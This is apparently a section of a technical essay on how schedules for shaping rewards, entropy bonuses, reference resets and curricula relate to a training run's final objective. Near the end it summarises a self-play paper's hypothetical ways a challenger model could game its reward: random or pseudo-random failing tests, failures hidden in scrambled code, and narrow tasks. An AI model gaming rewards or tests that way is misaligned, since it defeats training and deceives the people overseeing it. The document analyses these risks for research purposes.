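Many designers lower the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, as training goes on. Suppose pressing one button gives a reward of 1, pressing another gives 0, and the bonus is τ times the policy's entropy. The best policy then presses the first button with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)), which is 73% for τ = 1, 88% for τ = 0.5 and 99.3% for τ = 0.2. A bonus that stays fixed shifts the end point of training, as in damped self-play.

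*Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (2024) proves that, for a class of control problems, training converges to this shifted optimum if the bonus is fixed, and to the optimum of the objective without the bonus if the bonus decays at a suitable rate. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) reaches a similar result by lowering the bonus in stages. In these settings, the early losses affect only how training reaches its end point, which supports the final-objective reading. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also calls the return without the bonus the criterion "one wishes to optimize". But these proofs concern policies that training can adjust freely in each state, which is not true of neural networks. Ataraxos, for example, stopped learning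 well when its designers lowered a similar term too quickly.

Curiosity rewards shrink without a preset schedule. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two extra networks that take the game screen as input. One has fixed random parameters, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on the screens that the program has visited. The curiosity reward is the squared prediction error, so it is high on unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar.

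In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare and distant rewards, PPO averaged 8,152 points with this bonus and 2,497 without it. The human average was 4,753, which no earlier program had beaten without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Programs trained on the bonus alone still found more than half of the first level's rooms.

The bonus depends on everything the program has already seen, so the same policy receives a smaller bonus late in training than early on. If we count the predicting network as part of the learner's state, the update rule is fixed again, but the policy's parameters alone don't determine its return.

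A curiosity bonus doesn't always fade. Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so a program standing near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. Even with the better bonus, programs that had collected all the points they could reliably get often kept jumping over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the program's experience and therefore novel. A researcher has to check that the bonus has gone before treating the game score as the final objective.

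### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to win at Dota 2, but they trained it on a reward with many other parts. A win was worth 5, and the program also earned reward for gold, health and destroyed buildings. They set these weights at the start and later made only minor tweaks. What they changed on a schedule was how the five heroes on a team shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

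(1 − w)ρ + wρ̄

where w is the "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. With w = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and the others 0.6 each, while with w = 1 all five receive 2. The total is 10 either way. At w = 0, training ignores how a hero's actions affect its teammates' rewards, much as the bank ignored its customers' reactions, and at w = 1 it counts them fully. Berner and colleagues say that they ultimately care about w = 1 but started lower because the learning signal is then less noisy.

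When the researchers trained a second program from scratch, they raised w from 0.3 to 0.8. The program matched the original's skill before w reached the planned value of 1. The last loss it trained on therefore neither shared rewards fully nor rewarded only winning. If winning was the final objective, no stage of training used it as the loss.

An accident during the original run showed that the difference between the shaped reward and winning mattered. A member of the team found that setting 128 of the program's parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unaltered version to about 55%. Berner and colleagues believe that training had not produced this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same.

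### Resetting the reference model

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in language-model training, the accumulated penalty for moving away from the reference model eventually dominates the loss, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, as R-NaD does in games, and also resets the optimizer's state.

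In an idealized case, resets have the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose each stage fully optimizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each stage then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5 and a model that starts out right 1% of the time, the success rate after successive stages is 7%, 36%, 80% and 97%. A single stage with β = 0.125 would also reach 97%. With enough resets, only the reward matters, except that an answer the original model never gives stays at a probability of zero. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that this form of penalty puts a ceiling on performance for that reason.

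In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a small model in eight consecutive runs and reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped rising, rather than on a schedule set in advance. During training, they also added a new kind of task, penalized answers that never ended, and temporarily doubled the number of attempts per question. The model gained 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. Since a reset also clears the optimizer's memory, this comparison doesn't show that the old reference caused the drop.

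The whole-schedule reading can describe this sequence only afterwards, because each change depended on results that the researchers had not yet seen.

### Bonuses that leave the best policies unchanged

The final-objective reading is on firmest ground if the early bonuses never change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses for which this is guaranteed. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

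γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode, each intermediate state's Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of moves. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(first state) for every policy. All policies that start from the same state lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

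For example, suppose that a program can move from A to B and back, and that moving from B to the goal earns a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at B and 0 elsewhere. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of 4.5, and leaving B brings a penalty of 5. The discounted value of the round trip is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If the designer kept the bonus but left out the penalty, going back and forth forever would be worth 23.7, while going straight to the goal would be worth only 13.5. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in a loop when they gave it a bonus for progress towards a goal.

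Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Further changes may be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all of them.

A designer can shrink a potential-based bonus on any timetable without changing which policies are best, so the final objective is the objective throughout. Few of the schedules in use shrink a bonus of this kind. Entropy bonuses and curiosity rewards are not potential-based, and Berner and colleagues say they modelled their rewards only loosely on potential-based ones, so the guarantees don't apply. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

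The theorem covers which policies are best but doesn't determine which one training finds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding such a bonus has the same effect on every update as starting from different value estimates. The bonus changes the starting point but not the target, so it is harmless only if training reaches the same result from both starting points.

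### When the path decides the destination

Suppose a run has a single parameter x and follows the slope of

(x² − 1)² + 0.1x − βx

downhill from x = −1. The designers control β and always end at β = 0. The final function has two valleys, a better one near −1 and a worse one near +1. If x changes at a rate equal to minus the slope, the results are:

| Schedule for β | Final x | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
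| 0 throughout | −1.01 | −0.101 |
| From 2 to 0 over 20 units of time | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 unit of time | −1.01 | −0.101 |

While β is above 1.64, the left valley doesn't exist and x moves to the right. If β falls slowly, x has time to cross into the right valley, which persists until the end. If β falls quickly, the left valley reappears before x has crossed, and x returns to it.

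The added term is gone by the end of both runs that used it, but only one of them recovers, so lowering a bonus slowly is not always the safe choice. The same kind of term can also help. A run that starts at +1 ends in the better valley if the designers raise β slowly from −2 to 0.

On the final-objective reading, the slow run is a failure because its final loss is 0.2 higher than if x had stayed where it started. The whole-schedule reading doesn't justify this result either, because the left valley is again the lower one during the last 5% of the schedule, when β is below 0.1. x stays on the right because descent responds only to the local slope. The loss value is also an unreliable measure of success, since at the bottom of the right valley it rises from −2.09 at β = 2 to 0.10 at β = 0 even though the updates are working correctly.

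Berner and colleagues came across a possible real case. During the ten months of the original run, they added items and actions to the game a few at a time. Their second program had all of them from the start, and its skill fell as it began to use one item, the Divine Rapier. When they repeated the experiment without that item, the program's skill kept rising. The original program had encountered the Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up, so they suspect that the item made rewards too erratic for a program with low team spirit. They did not test this explanation.

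### Curricula that another learner sets

In a curriculum, the tasks change and the reward for solving them stays the same. Some curricula adapt to the learner and still have a fixed objective. Suppose the designers weight each task in a fixed set by p(1 − p), where p is the program's current success rate on that task, much as AlphaStar's league could favour opponents of similar strength. Plain policy gradients then perform gradient ascent on the sum of p²/2 − p³/3 over the tasks, by the same chain-rule argument as for the league. This sum is a fixed function that increases with each success rate.

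A second learner can also choose the tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one network to build mazes for another. If the builder's only aim is to make the learner fail, it can build mazes with no way out, from which the learner gets nothing useful. They therefore rewarded the builder for regret, the best possible return in a maze minus the learner's return. Suppose that faster solutions earn more:

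| Maze | Best return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, not yet learned | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Short, not yet learned | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Already learned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A builder rewarded for low learner returns gets the same reward for each of the first three mazes. A builder rewarded for high regret chooses the short maze that the learner can't yet solve, then moves on to harder ones as the learner improves.

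The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a third network, an antagonist that tries to solve the same mazes. They proved that if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the other two together play a best response to the learner, the learner's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Worst-case regret depends only on the learner's parameters and the set of possible mazes, so this changing curriculum has a fixed objective, as adversarial training does when the adversary plays its best response. The learner solved a hand-made labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for one trained against a plain adversary and none for one trained on random mazes.

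Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach the equilibrium. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows that many policies can share the lowest worst-case regret but differ greatly on common levels. Many later systems replace regret with rough estimates of it or, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), favour levels that the learner only sometimes solves. The equilibrium theorem doesn't cover these substitutes.

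In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one language model plays both challenger and solver, inserting bugs into real software and repairing them. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the challenger's reward is 1 − 1.8s, except that it is −0.8 when every attempt fails. With eight attempts per bug and a true success rate of p, the expected reward is

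1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸]

which is highest at p = 0.26. (The paper puts the best rate at around 0.2.) The challenger does best if it can hold the solver at that rate, and an appendix describes ways to do so that teach the solver nothing:

- **Random failure.** The challenger writes a test that passes 26% of the time whatever the solver does. If the rules forbid random tests, the test can compute a pseudo-random result from the text of the solver's code. If the tests are fixed, the challenger can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that nobody can find it.
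- **Tunnel vision.** The challenger sticks to one kind of task and adjusts a single measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. The solver improves for a while, but it can't learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length, so its progress eventually stops.

In the first case, the solver's best response is to do nothing. The two roles are then at an equilibrium, which is the end state their rewards define but not the one the designers wanted. The paper therefore recommends against training the roles to equilibrium, and advises designers to keep the challenger close to its original instructions and base its tasks on large amounts of real code.

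The challenger showed no sign of these strategies in the experiments, which lasted 150 training steps. The model gained 10.4 percentage points on one set of real software problems and 7.8 on another. It also did better than a model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play, so the moving curriculum was useful. But when the researchers stopped rewarding the challenger for difficulty, the results barely changed. The difficulty reward, which makes the bad equilibrium attractive, had hardly influenced the challenger, so the gains don't show that longer training would be safe.

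### What would tell the readings apart

One test is to start several runs from the same parameters, give them different schedules that end in the same loss, and continue each until it stops improving. If all the runs reach the same score and behave alike, the final objective is enough to explain the result. If the differences persist, as in the two-valley example, a researcher also needs to know the schedule to predict where a run will end.

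Planning the changes in advance would not make the schedule the run's objective. If the designers changed the plan for the last stage, every update before that stage would stay the same, because each update depends only on the current loss. Training that optimized the whole schedule would prepare for later stages, for example by allowing a higher loss now to avoid getting stuck later, but ordinary training doesn't do this. This also counts against the claim that early updates optimize the final objective, unless the early bonuses leave the best policies unchanged or the designers have some other reason to expect both losses to lead to the same result.

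The designer reading predicts instead that if a schedule starts to produce bad results, something outside the updates should change it. When OpenAI's program lost skill as the team phased in a new action, the team undid the change and tried again more slowly. NVIDIA's researchers reset the reference model when scores fell. By the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, the agent in these cases is the training process together with the people who adjust it, like the thermostat together with its designers.

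Developers can automate part of this work. Suppose a program reset the reference model whenever the validation score fell, and chose among schedules by their effect on that score. The training process, which would now include this program, would adapt without its designers intervening, and its goal would be to improve the validation score.
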